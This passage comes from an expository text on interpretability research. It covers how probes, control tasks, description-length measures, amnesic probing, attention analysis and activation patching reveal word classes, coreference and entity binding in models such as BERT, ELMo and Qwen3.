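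Researchers can also ask at which layer of a transformer the word class becomes available. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) gave its probes a weighted mixture of all the layers of the 24-layer BERT. Each probe learned the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which add up to 1, together with its other parameters. The "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under these weights.

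$$\bar{E} = \sum_{\ell} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

is then the average layer that the probe relied on. As a second measure, they trained one probe on layer 0 (the word vectors before any context has entered), another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each extra layer improved the score.

By both measures, word classes came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. Engineers used to build language systems as a chain of programs in much the same order, the "pipeline" in the title.

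The order held only on average. One test sentence began "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where China Today is a television network. The probes labelled "today" as a common noun and a date in the lower layers, then as part of a name in higher layers. Such cases were rare, and Tenney and colleagues had to search for ambiguous sentences because 89% of the word-class tags were already right at layer 0.

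These models all date from 2018 and are small by current standards, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the dispute about how to interpret such scores applies to probes on any model.

### Is the probe doing the learning?

A probe is trained on labels that the language model never had, so it may learn word classes that the model did not. Even if each vector only identified its word, a large enough probe could memorise from the annotators' tags that "table" is a noun and "arrive" is a verb. It would then score well on a model that had no word classes.

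Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. "Record" might become an adverb, and it would then count as an adverb everywhere, whether the sentence used it as a noun or as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by working out which word a vector belongs to and memorising that word's tag. The measure they proposed is

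$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

A probe with high selectivity is good at finding word classes and bad at memorising arbitrary facts about words.

Hewitt and Liang tested the first layer of ELMo on the Penn Treebank. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A larger probe, with 1,000 units of its own between the vector and the tags, got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any set of tags. Probes of this second kind were at least as popular as linear ones at the time. When Hewitt and Liang cut the larger probe's 1,000 units to 10, it still got 97.2% of the real tags right, so the other 990 units had added almost nothing for word classes, but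 its score on the random tags fell to 80.6%.

They also compared ELMo's two layers with a version in which the layers that bring in context had random, untrained parameters. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Vectors | Real tags (% right) | Random tags (% right) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

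In the first row, training the layers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a score of 97% does not by itself prove that a model has learned grammar. Untrained layers still mix information from neighbouring words into each vector in an arbitrary but consistent way, and the probe can learn from the tags how to interpret it. The baseline does include some learning, because the word vectors fed into these layers came from the trained ELMo.

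Selectivity separates the three more clearly. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes do well on the first layer partly because individual words are easier to identify there. They are harder to identify in the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% must be relying more on something ELMo learned. Comparisons between layers also become less certain, because ELMo's first layer represents word classes better than its second by accuracy but worse by selectivity.

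Hewitt and Liang also found that the two probes made different kinds of mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the larger probe detecting signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combining them into its own category. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

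### What random tags can't control for

The control task differs from the real task in two ways, and either could cause a gap between the two scores. Tags in the real task follow a pattern across words, whereas in the control task the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unknown words. Tags in the real task also depend on context. As *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has only one tag in the control task.

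*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a prompt to get the tags from the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points less than on real ones, which made it the least selective of the probes compared. The paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume the model's vectors contain nothing useful for predicting random tags, which may not be true, because the vectors contain the identity of the word and that determines its random tag.

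Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for word classes, with a random tag for each word in its data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will work when researchers transplant it. A probe could do well just by detecting how far along the chain the state came from, so the paper assigns random labels to positions instead of words. High selectivity does rule out the possibility that the probe is only memorising words, which was the original worry. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying model internals, states that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the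 target property", which is too strong given the two critiques.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argued that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because it leaves out how much work the probe had to do. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the model's vectors for a text, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe, sending the tags would cost

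$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the tag of word $i$ and $h_i$ is its vector. This is the familiar cross-entropy loss, measured in bits and added up over all the words. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message has to pay for that too.

In the "online" version of the method, Alice sends the tags in blocks. She sends the first block without any probe, at $\log_2 45 = 5.5$ bits per tag if there are 45 tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. In the experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the total roughly doubled at each step. The full cost is

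$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{block } i+1),$$

where $K$ is the number of tags, $t_1$ is the size of the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe after training on the first $i$ blocks.

If the vectors separate nouns and verbs well, a probe needs only a few hundred examples to become good. It may soon give the right tags a probability of 0.9, and each of them then takes 0.15 bits to encode. With random tags, what the probe has learned about "record" doesn't help with "table", so the tag of a new word still takes more bits, however many other words the probe has seen. The online code length is therefore shorter when a probe learns quickly.

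In the "variational" version, Alice sends the probe itself, with a penalty for complicated probes, and then the tags. The two methods gave similar results on ELMo and the Penn Treebank. This table shows the variational results. A kilobit is about a thousand bits, and layer 0 is again the word vectors before any context is added.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
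|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

Voita and Titov deliberately used a large probe with low selectivity. At layer 1, its accuracy on real and random tags differed by less than 6 points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to describe. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so judging by accuracy alone, ELMo's word vectors would encode random tags better than word classes. The description length was correctly shorter for the real tags. Description lengths also stayed stable across ten different probe sizes and designs, so researchers don't have to search for a highly selective probe first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the method.

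The training text has about 950,000 words, so encoding the real tags at layer 1 takes roughly 0.09 bits per word, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Encoding them without a probe would take about 60 times as many. I think the 0.09 figure is the most informative one about word classes in ELMo, because it is so small that the probe itself can't contain much information about them.

The real tags are easiest to extract from layer 1, while the gap in difficulty between real and random tags is widest at layer 2. These two comparisons measure slightly different things, and the question of which layer represents word classes best is too vague to have a single answer.

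It is easy to show that a model's vectors contain information about word classes, because any vector that preserves a sentence contains everything needed to tag its words, just as the written sentence does. The better experiments measure how accessible that information is. In ELMo and BERT, it is so accessible that a simple weighted sum of a vector's numbers is nearly always enough to find a word's class.

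### Present but unused

Information can be accessible in a model's vectors without affecting its predictions. To test for this, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed information about word classes from the vectors of the 12-layer BERT and measured how its predictions changed.

They began by training a linear probe for word classes. Each tag's weights define a direction in the space of vectors, and the researchers removed those directions. For a single direction $w$, the new vector is

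$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

In the example with "record", $w$ is (1, 0). The noun's vector (1.5, 0.2) and the verb's vector (−0.5, 0.2) both become (0, 0.2), so no probe can tell them apart. In a vector of 768 numbers, the same information usually lies along other directions too. The researchers therefore repeated the step with new probes until one was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common tag. They then used the resulting vectors to compute BERT's predictions.

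Removing directions could harm the predictions whatever information those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. They also ran each experiment twice, once with the word visible to BERT and once with it hidden, as in BERT's training. When the word is visible, BERT can mostly copy it, so it gets 94% right.

| Property removed | Word | Directions removed (of 768) | % of words right before | After random removal | After removing the property |
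|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classes, 12 tags | visible | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Word classes, 12 tags | hidden | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Word classes, 45 tags | visible | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Word classes, 45 tags | hidden | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Starts of phrases | visible | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Starts of phrases | hidden | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |

The second row is the most useful. Both conditions removed nearly a third of the directions in BERT's vector, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the directions were random and by 23.7 points when they were the ones for word classes. This is good evidence that BERT uses word classes, or something closely tied to them, to fill in hidden words. The results for 45 tags are harder to interpret, because removing 675 of the 768 directions more than halves the accuracy even when the directions are random.

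The results were quite different for the starts of phrases. With the word visible, a probe identified them with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information made no real difference to BERT's word predictions, and their accuracy rose slightly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers and no longer need it in the final one.

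Over the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal. Six properties are too few to establish that there is no relation, and the researchers removed very different numbers of directions for different properties. But the phrase result is enough to show that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property. A weak correlation also makes sense, because probe accuracy depends on how easily the labels separate and how common the most common label is, while the damage depends on how much a label narrows down the word. If the next word begins a phrase, it could be almost anything, but a determiner has to be one of a few words such as "the" or "a".

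### Which classes matter

That difference appears within the word classes too. When Elazar and colleagues removed all 12 tags with the words hidden, BERT's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions. On nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%, and on verbs from 46.7% to 35.0%. In place of "and", "of" and "a", BERT now predicted words such as "rotate", "say" and "final".

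They also removed one distinction at a time. Removing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered overall accuracy from 57.0% to 51.0%. Removing the one for nouns lowered it to 55.8%, and removing the one for verbs lowered it to 55.6%. Removing random directions also lowered it, to between 56.1% and 56.5%, so most of the small loss for nouns and verbs may have nothing to do with grammar.

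BERT clearly depends on information about word classes as a whole, but the evidence that it depends on a separate category of nouns, the standard example of a learned word class, is weak. One possible reason is that the distinction survives in a form the method can't remove, because deleting directions only stops linear probes from detecting it. Another is that knowing a hidden word is a noun doesn't help much in predicting it, because there are thousands of nouns.

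Another weakness of the method is that removing word class may also remove features that merely go together with it, such as position in the sentence. To check this, the researchers gave BERT back the correct tag of each word and retrained the output step. In the test that used 12 tags and hid the words to be predicted, accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. The researchers took this as a sign that they had removed little else. But BERT never had the correct tags of hidden words before, and this extra information could make up for other losses. The researchers acknowledge that they may have removed unrelated properties too, and they advise caution about causal conclusions.

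Removing word classes from one layer at a time gave results that did not match Tenney and colleagues' pipeline. With the words visible, a probe could find the classes easily at every layer, but removing them did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where accuracy fell by 41 points. With the words hidden, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the classes accurately only towards the last layers. After removal from layer 2, later layers recovered little of the information, and probes on them scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always choosing the most common tag. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to the layer where the model needs the information. The two studies used BERTs of different sizes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

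### Reliability

The probe scores do not measure how reliably a model applies word classes, because the probe, not the model, assigns the tags. A model could also average 97% while often failing on "record", because the large majority of words hardly ever change class.

A better test is whether the model's own predictions belong to the right class. Elazar and colleagues used an automatic tagger to check BERT's predictions at 12,700 places where the original text had a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark. The intact model predicted a noun or a verb at only 200 of them (1.6%). After they removed the information about word classes from the model, the number rose to 3,982 (31%). So BERT very reliably recognised where ordinary English text needed a function word or a punctuation mark. The count doesn't cover places where the text had a noun or a verb, although predicting a verb in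 place of a noun would be a more informative mistake.

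## How does a model link a pronoun to the right person or thing?

Researchers can look for a word's class in a single vector, but coreference connects two expressions. The obvious first test is therefore to check whether any attention head at the position of "she" gives most of its weight to "Mary".

### The head in layer 5

Clark and colleagues ran this test on all 144 heads of the smaller BERT, a base model. For each word, they treated the other word that received the most weight from a head as that head's prediction. They scored the predictions against human labels to find the best heads, but they trained no classifier for this test. The usual objection to probes, that the probe may have learned the task itself, therefore doesn't apply.

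Much of BERT's attention has little to do with grammar. Some heads give most of their weight to the next or previous word. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the weight falls on a marker that shows where each passage ends. A head's weights at each position have to add up to 1, so it can't give everything zero weight. Clark and colleagues suggest that the marker is a harmless place to put weight when a head's function doesn't apply. They estimated that, from layer 5 upwards, shifting weight to or from the marker would barely change BERT's predictions.

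Other heads match grammatical relations closely. To measure this, Clark and colleagues used a version of the Penn Treebank in which each word depends on one other word, its governor. In "she repaired the watch", "the" depends on "watch", while "she" and "watch" both depend on "repaired". (Linguists usually call the governor the "head", which would be confusing here.) Many governors are easy to guess from their position, so the baseline for each relation always guessed the same position, such as "the next word", using whichever position worked best.

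| Relation | Example | Best head (% right) | Best fixed position (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | "the" to "watch" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | "watch" to "repaired" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | "was" to "repaired" | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessor to noun | "her" to "watch" | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "shop" to "window" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
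| Subject to verb | "she" to "repaired" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Each row shows the best of 144 heads, which slightly overstates BERT's ability, but leads of more than 40 points are too large to be due to chance. The last row shows that no single head analyses whole sentences, since the best one found the right governor for 34.5% of words, not much better than always choosing the next word.

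To test coreference, Clark and colleagues used the OntoNotes texts from the 2012 contest, cut to 128 tokens. For every expression that the annotators had linked to an earlier one, they checked whether each attention head, at the expression's main word, put the most weight on the main word of a correct antecedent. The fourth head in layer 5 did so unusually often.

| Method | All (% right) | Pronouns | Names | Other noun phrases |
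|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other expression | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest one with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT, layer 5, head 4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rule-based system tries four rules in order, taking the nearest match at each stage. It looks for an expression with exactly the same words, then one with the same main word, then one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any expression. One attention head from a model trained without coreference labels came within four points of this system's score. A neural system trained on coreference labels scored 83%, but it was tested on full documents and found the expressions differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

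The task is easier than resolving coreference in ordinary text because every expression in the test had an antecedent, so the head never had to detect that an expression was new. Any correct antecedent counted, including an earlier pronoun such as "she". Choosing the nearest expression with the same main word was right for 47% of pronouns, so a head could score quite well by matching identical words. The head did better, especially on noun phrases other than names, where it beat word matching by 18 points. Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match words with similar meanings.

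### Sentence structure and the 2020 paper

Finding an antecedent often requires sentence structure. In "Mary's sister hurt herself", the person who got hurt is the sister, although "Mary" is also a woman's name. If each head covers only one or two relations, BERT's knowledge of structure would have to come from many heads together. Clark and colleagues tested this with a probe that combines all the heads. It gives word $i$ a probability of being the governor of word $j$:

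$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k} w_k\, a^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, a^{k}_{ji}\right),$$

where $a^{k}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives to word $j$ at word $i$, and $w_k$ and $u_k$ are numbers that the probe learns from the treebank. This probe found 61% of governors. A version that could also adjust the importance of each head to the two words, using their GloVe vectors, found 77%. The words alone take a probe a long way, though: with GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention weights, a small network found 58%.

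John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had looked for structure in BERT's vectors instead. Their structural probe, published in 2019, learns a matrix $B$ that makes the squared distance

$$d(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

as close as possible to the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the annotators' tree. In "she repaired the watch", "the" is one link from "watch" and two from "repaired". With good estimates of all the distances in a sentence, one can rebuild the tree by joining the closest words. For BERT, trees rebuilt in this way had about 80% of the right links, ignoring their direction.

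The main criticism of this probe is that it may rely on which words tend to go together. "Watch" is a likely object of "repaired" in almost any sentence, so a probe can often predict the link from the two words' meanings. In 2021, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested such probes on grammatical nonsense, where the words' meanings don't help. The probes did worse than on normal sentences, but still beat simple baselines in most cases.

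In 2020, Manning and colleagues brought together the work on attention heads and the structural probe in the paper that van Duijn and colleagues cite for coreference and word classes. The paper gives direct evidence for coreference, but less evidence for word classes than the citation implies. In the introduction, Manning and colleagues list word classes among the things the models capture and say that the experiments will show this. That page appears in course slides (O'Connor (2023), in *Neural Language Models and BERT*), and Stanford HAI's *How AI Systems Use Mad Libs to Teach Themselves Grammar* describes the team as finding that BERT learned to identify nouns and verbs. But in the abstract, they claim only grammatical relations, coreference and distances in the tree. The attention analysis and the structural probe both measure relations between pairs of words, and neither assigns a class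 to a word.

One attention head in BERT links determiners to their nouns 94% of the time, which it couldn't do unless something in BERT distinguished determiners from other words. This is some indirect evidence for word classes, but the probing and removal experiments by Liu, Elazar and their colleagues are much better evidence.

### Better at grammar than at reference

A large attention weight on "Mary" shows that a head takes information from that word, but not what information ends up in the vector at "she". Lepori and McCoy (2020) examined BERT's pronoun vectors with representational similarity analysis, which checks whether items that are alike in some respect also have similar vectors. They found that a pronoun's vector reflects the pronoun's antecedent.

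Such a vector might record only that the antecedent is one woman, not which woman. That would be enough to predict "she" and "her" later on. In *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) tried to separate knowledge of a pronoun's grammar from knowledge of what it refers to. They expected models to learn the grammar, such as agreement in gender and number, but not that a pronoun and its antecedent refer to the same individual.

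They compared two base models, both trained on Wikipedia text by next-word prediction. One was TransformerXL, a transformer with 151 million parameters. The other was AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network with 126 million. For every pronoun in the test, the probe had to find an antecedent among the 60 preceding tokens. It transformed each vector $h_i$ into a new vector $o_i$ and compared it with the pronoun's own transformed vector $o_t$:

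$$o_i = \max(0,\, W h_i + b), \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(o_i \cdot o_t)}{\sum_m \exp(o_m \cdot o_t)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ belongs to an antecedent. The probe learns $W$ and $b$ from 4,949 labelled pronouns and is tested on 45,665.

The probe was right 75.9% of the time with the transformer's vectors and 64.8% with the recurrent network's. Choosing the nearest earlier copy of the same pronoun gave 61.3%. Choosing the token whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's, which requires no training, gave only 48.5% for the transformer, so training the probe mattered a great deal. Sorodoc and colleagues conclude that the information is easy to extract, since one layer and about 5,000 examples were enough. That seems fair, although the layer isn't small. $W$ and $b$ contain about 666,000 numbers for the transformer and about 261,000 for the recurrent network, whose vectors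 are shorter. Part of the gap between the two models may come from the transformer's larger probe.

The antecedents selected by the probe usually agreed with the pronoun in number. When the probe linked a singular pronoun to a noun phrase, that phrase was singular 98.7% of the time. For plural pronouns, the phrase was plural only 72.5% of the time, but some of the mismatches are correct, because "they" can refer to a singular noun such as "the audience".

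Telling individuals apart was harder. Sorodoc and colleagues sorted the test cases by whether the 60 tokens also contained a pronoun that referred to someone or something else.

| Pronouns for other referents nearby | Share of cases (%) | Transformer (% right) | Random choice among the pronouns (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 81.8 | 100 |
| At least one | 74.1 | 73.8 | 32.0 |
| One with the same number | 37.2 | 65.3 | 26.6 |
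| The same pronoun | 10.3 | 49.1 | 20.3 |
| One with the same gender | 4.8 | 48.6 | 15.7 |

When two men are both "he", agreement doesn't distinguish them, and the probe was right only about half the time, though that was still far better than a random choice. Nouns caused the same problem. In a Bible passage where a servant girl of the high priest looks closely at Peter, the probe linked "him" to the priest instead of Peter.

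"It" was the hardest pronoun, probably because it can refer to almost anything. The antecedent involved a verb, as when "it" refers to an event, in about 18% of the cases the probe got wrong and under 2% of those it got right. A model of this kind would therefore be more likely to fail on "she took it as a bad omen" than on "she took it to a shop".

In a second experiment, the probe had to judge whether two pronouns from anywhere in a document referred to the same individual. Sorodoc and colleagues compared pairs of identical pronouns at equal distances, to rule out effects of the word and the distance. Pairs with the same referent had more similar vectors, and the difference was larger in the transformer. But similarity fell so fast with distance that two nearby mentions of different people were often more similar than two distant mentions of one person. When the researchers tried to group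 the mentions across a whole document, they got nothing useful. The models therefore had something like a local record of who is who, but this probe found no lasting record of each individual. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one may well do better.

### Why attention isn't proof of use

A large attention weight from "she" to "Mary" does not by itself show that the model has resolved the pronoun, for two reasons. First, the attention head multiplies the value vector at "Mary" by the weight, so a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Second, after a few layers the vector at "Mary" also contains information from other words, so the head may be collecting information about something other than Mary.

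Later layers can also leave a head's output unused. Clark and colleagues cite other researchers who changed attention weights substantially without changing a model's predictions, and others who removed many of BERT's heads with little loss in performance. They reply that they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, and that a head which tracks coreference is interesting whether or not a given task uses it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether BERT's predictions depend on the head in layer 5.

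Attention weights can also miss things that a model has learned. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, examined the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have 384 heads each. They too found heads that specialised in particular grammatical relations. BERT's best head for direct objects was right 86.4% of the time, against 40.5% for the best fixed position and 12.9% for a BERT with random parameters. They then built a complete tree for each sentence from the links with the most weight, starting from the correct word, which they supplied. These trees were barely better than trees made by linking each word to its neighbour.

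Other methods had found far more sentence structure in the same kind of model, so Htut and colleagues concluded that attention weights may not reveal much of what BERT has learned. Clark's 77% came from a different method, so it conflicts with this conclusion less than it seems to. Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all the heads together and also gave it the words, while Htut and colleagues read one head at a time and trained nothing.

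They also trained BERT further on two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The heads' grammatical patterns hardly changed, although the tasks are very different. None of these experiments tests whether a head affects the output, which would require interfering with the head.

### Activation patching and path patching

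Activation patching replaces one internal state of a model with the corresponding state from another input. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different predictions. For example, the first prompt might be "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", and the second might replace "sister" with "bike".

After the prompt with the sister, "them" is a natural continuation. After the prompt with the bike it's odd, because people don't wave at bikes, and "her" is better. The prompts need to have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The researcher then does the following:

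1. Run the model on the "sister" prompt and record the probability of "them".
2. Run it on the "bike" prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run the "sister" prompt again, but replace one state, such as one head's output at one word, with the saved state from the "bike" prompt. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new probability of "them".

The effect is the percentage change

$$M = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{original}}}.$$

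If replacing a head's output lowers the probability of "them" from 0.60 to 0.45, then $M$ is −25%. If the probability stays at 0.60, either the head does not contribute to the choice or other parts of the model compensate for its loss.

A head in layer 13 may affect the output through a head in layer 23, and activation patching measures the combined effect of all such routes. Path patching isolates one route. The researcher makes the same replacement but holds the other components at their values from the original run, so the change can only reach the output directly. If activation patching shows a large effect and path patching shows none, the head works entirely through later components. The researcher can also end the path at a later head to find out which earlier heads influence it.

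Both methods test only the difference between the two prompts. "Sister" and "bike" differ in whether they can form a "them" with Mary, but also in whether they refer to a person, so a head that only detects people might show an effect too.

### A circuit for "them"

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, used these methods on this pair of sentences. They generated 300 "sister" prompts and 300 "bike" prompts, varying the names, genders and verbs. They chose verbs that don't suit objects, such as "laughed at" and "nodded at". Of the "sister" prompts, they kept only those for which the model predicted a plural pronoun. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

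Path patching showed that only one attention layer, layer 23, affected the probability of "them" directly. From there they worked backwards and found three groups of heads. In the order in which the model runs them, these are:

- *Pronoun interpretation* (layer 13, head 6). At "he", this head gives most weight to "John", and at "her" to "Mary". When the researchers added "them" to the end of the prompt, the head gave weight to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", most of it to "and" and "sister". It affects around 25% of the probability difference.
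- *Plurality formation* (mainly layer 17, head 9). At the last word, "at", this head spreads its weight over the whole of "Mary and her sister". With the bike, the weight stops at "her". If the phrase is "Mary with her sister", almost none falls on the sister.
- *Pronoun selection* (layer 23, heads 12 and 13). At "at", these heads give most weight to "Mary" and "sister", with more on "sister". With the bike, head 12 gives its weight to "Mary". Among all the heads, these two had the strongest effect on the probability of "them".

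The head in layer 13 does what Clark's head did in BERT, but the patching adds evidence that the layer 13 head influences the prediction. The selection heads resemble the "name mover" heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 in 2022. Those heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output.

To find out how the selection heads get their information, Dang and colleagues separately patched the heads' queries, keys and values. Replacing the key or the value at "sister" sharply lowered the probability of "them", while replacing the query at "at" made no difference. So the signal for a plural is already present at "sister" when the selection heads use it, and several heads in layers 15 to 21 help put it there. The head in layer 17 had the strongest influence.

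This explanation describes the layer-17 head by its weights at "at", the last word, but those weights can't explain the head's measured effect on the value vector at "sister". In a model of this design, nothing computed at a later word can affect an earlier one, so the head must have that effect through what it does at "sister" or before. The patching result may well be right, but the account of how this head "forms" the plural is more speculative than it appears in the diagram.

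The more weight the two selection heads gave to "sister" compared with "Mary", the more probable the plural pronoun was compared with the singular (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). The analysis pooled the "sister" and "bike" prompts, so much of this correlation could just reflect the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

The researchers can't rule out that the circuit's heads also serve purposes other than coreference. A late feed-forward layer also strongly affects "them", but the researchers didn't work out what it does. They tested only plurals formed by joining two expressions in one phrase. In "John met Mary at the shop. They bought some milk", the model would have to combine John and Mary from separate parts of the sentence to interpret "they".

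### The match with human preferences

Experiments with human readers had already shown that "Mary and Emma" becomes "they" more easily than "Mary and her dog" does, and that "with" makes a plural less likely than "and". Dang and colleagues checked whether the models have the same preferences. Using about 350 prompts, they fitted a regression to the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular. Adding up its coefficients for pairs of different gender gives these values:

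| Pair | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Two names ("Mary", "David") | +0.33 | −0.34 |
| Name and relative ("Mary", "her brother") | +0.13 | −0.46 |
| Name and object ("Mary", "her bike") | −0.53 | −0.63 |

A positive number means the plural is more likely. The pattern has the same direction as the human results in every column and row. Whether the two people had the same gender made no significant difference when "and" joined them.

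The low values for objects are weaker evidence than they look, because the verbs rule out objects. A model could avoid "them" just by learning that people don't wave at bikes, without learning anything about grouping. The contrast between "and" and "with" is more convincing, because someone could just as easily wave at Mary and David in either case. The comparison with people relies on published findings, and nobody gave these prompts to human readers.

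The by-catch argument needs evidence from models that had received only self-supervised training. GPT-2 medium, on which Dang and colleagues repeated the analysis, is such a base model. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3 in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and Dang and colleagues don't specify which they used. The GPT-2 results are therefore the safer evidence that word prediction alone can produce such a circuit. Those results include selection heads and a plurality head, but no interpretation head, which is the part of the circuit closest to ordinary coreference.

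### Keeping track of who has what

Choosing between "them" and "her" depends largely on grammatical number. In "Mary lent John her watch, and a week later he gave it back", a model also needs to connect John with the watch. Researchers call this binding, which means recording which property belongs to which person, even when the same words could combine in other ways.

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt investigated binding in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). Suppose a text states that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok. They found that the vectors at these words behave roughly like sums:

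$$h_{\text{Alice}} \approx f(\text{Alice}) + b_1, \qquad h_{\text{Paris}} \approx g(\text{Paris}) + c_1,$$

$$h_{\text{Bob}} \approx f(\text{Bob}) + b_2, \qquad h_{\text{Bangkok}} \approx g(\text{Bangkok}) + c_2.$$

The terms $f$ and $g$ depend on the word, while $b$ and $c$ act as matching tags. To complete "Bob lives in", the model retrieves the city whose tag matches Bob's. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts. They then used it to swap the tags on the two names, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, which are base models.

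This is closer to a notion of individuals than anything Sorodoc and colleagues found in their smaller models. Such a tag would let a model distinguish two women who are both referred to as "she". But the texts were short and simple, and they repeated the name where ordinary writing would use a pronoun.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of later training. Their texts list objects in labelled boxes, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, a base model, they traced a circuit that finds the position of the right box in the list and then fetches the object from there. They then looked for the same circuit in versions of the model with further training. One of these, trained on arithmetic, was much better at the task but used the same circuit. It did better mainly because it handled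 the position information more accurately. So in this task, at least, the model had already learned the mechanism from word prediction, and later training improved it.

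## How reliable is the coreference that models learn?

A model could contain something like BERT's coreference head, or the circuit for "them", and still get many pronouns wrong, because other components can outweigh a head that has found the right antecedent. Researchers have to test the model's answers to find out how often it makes these mistakes.

### The trophy and the suitcase

The best-known test of coreference is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2012 and named after Terry Winograd. Winograd's program from the early 1970s followed typed instructions to move blocks around a simulated world, and had to work out which block a pronoun meant. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or short phrase, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy did not fit into the suitcase because it was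 too small", "it" refers to the suitcase, but changing "small" to "large" makes "it" refer to the trophy.

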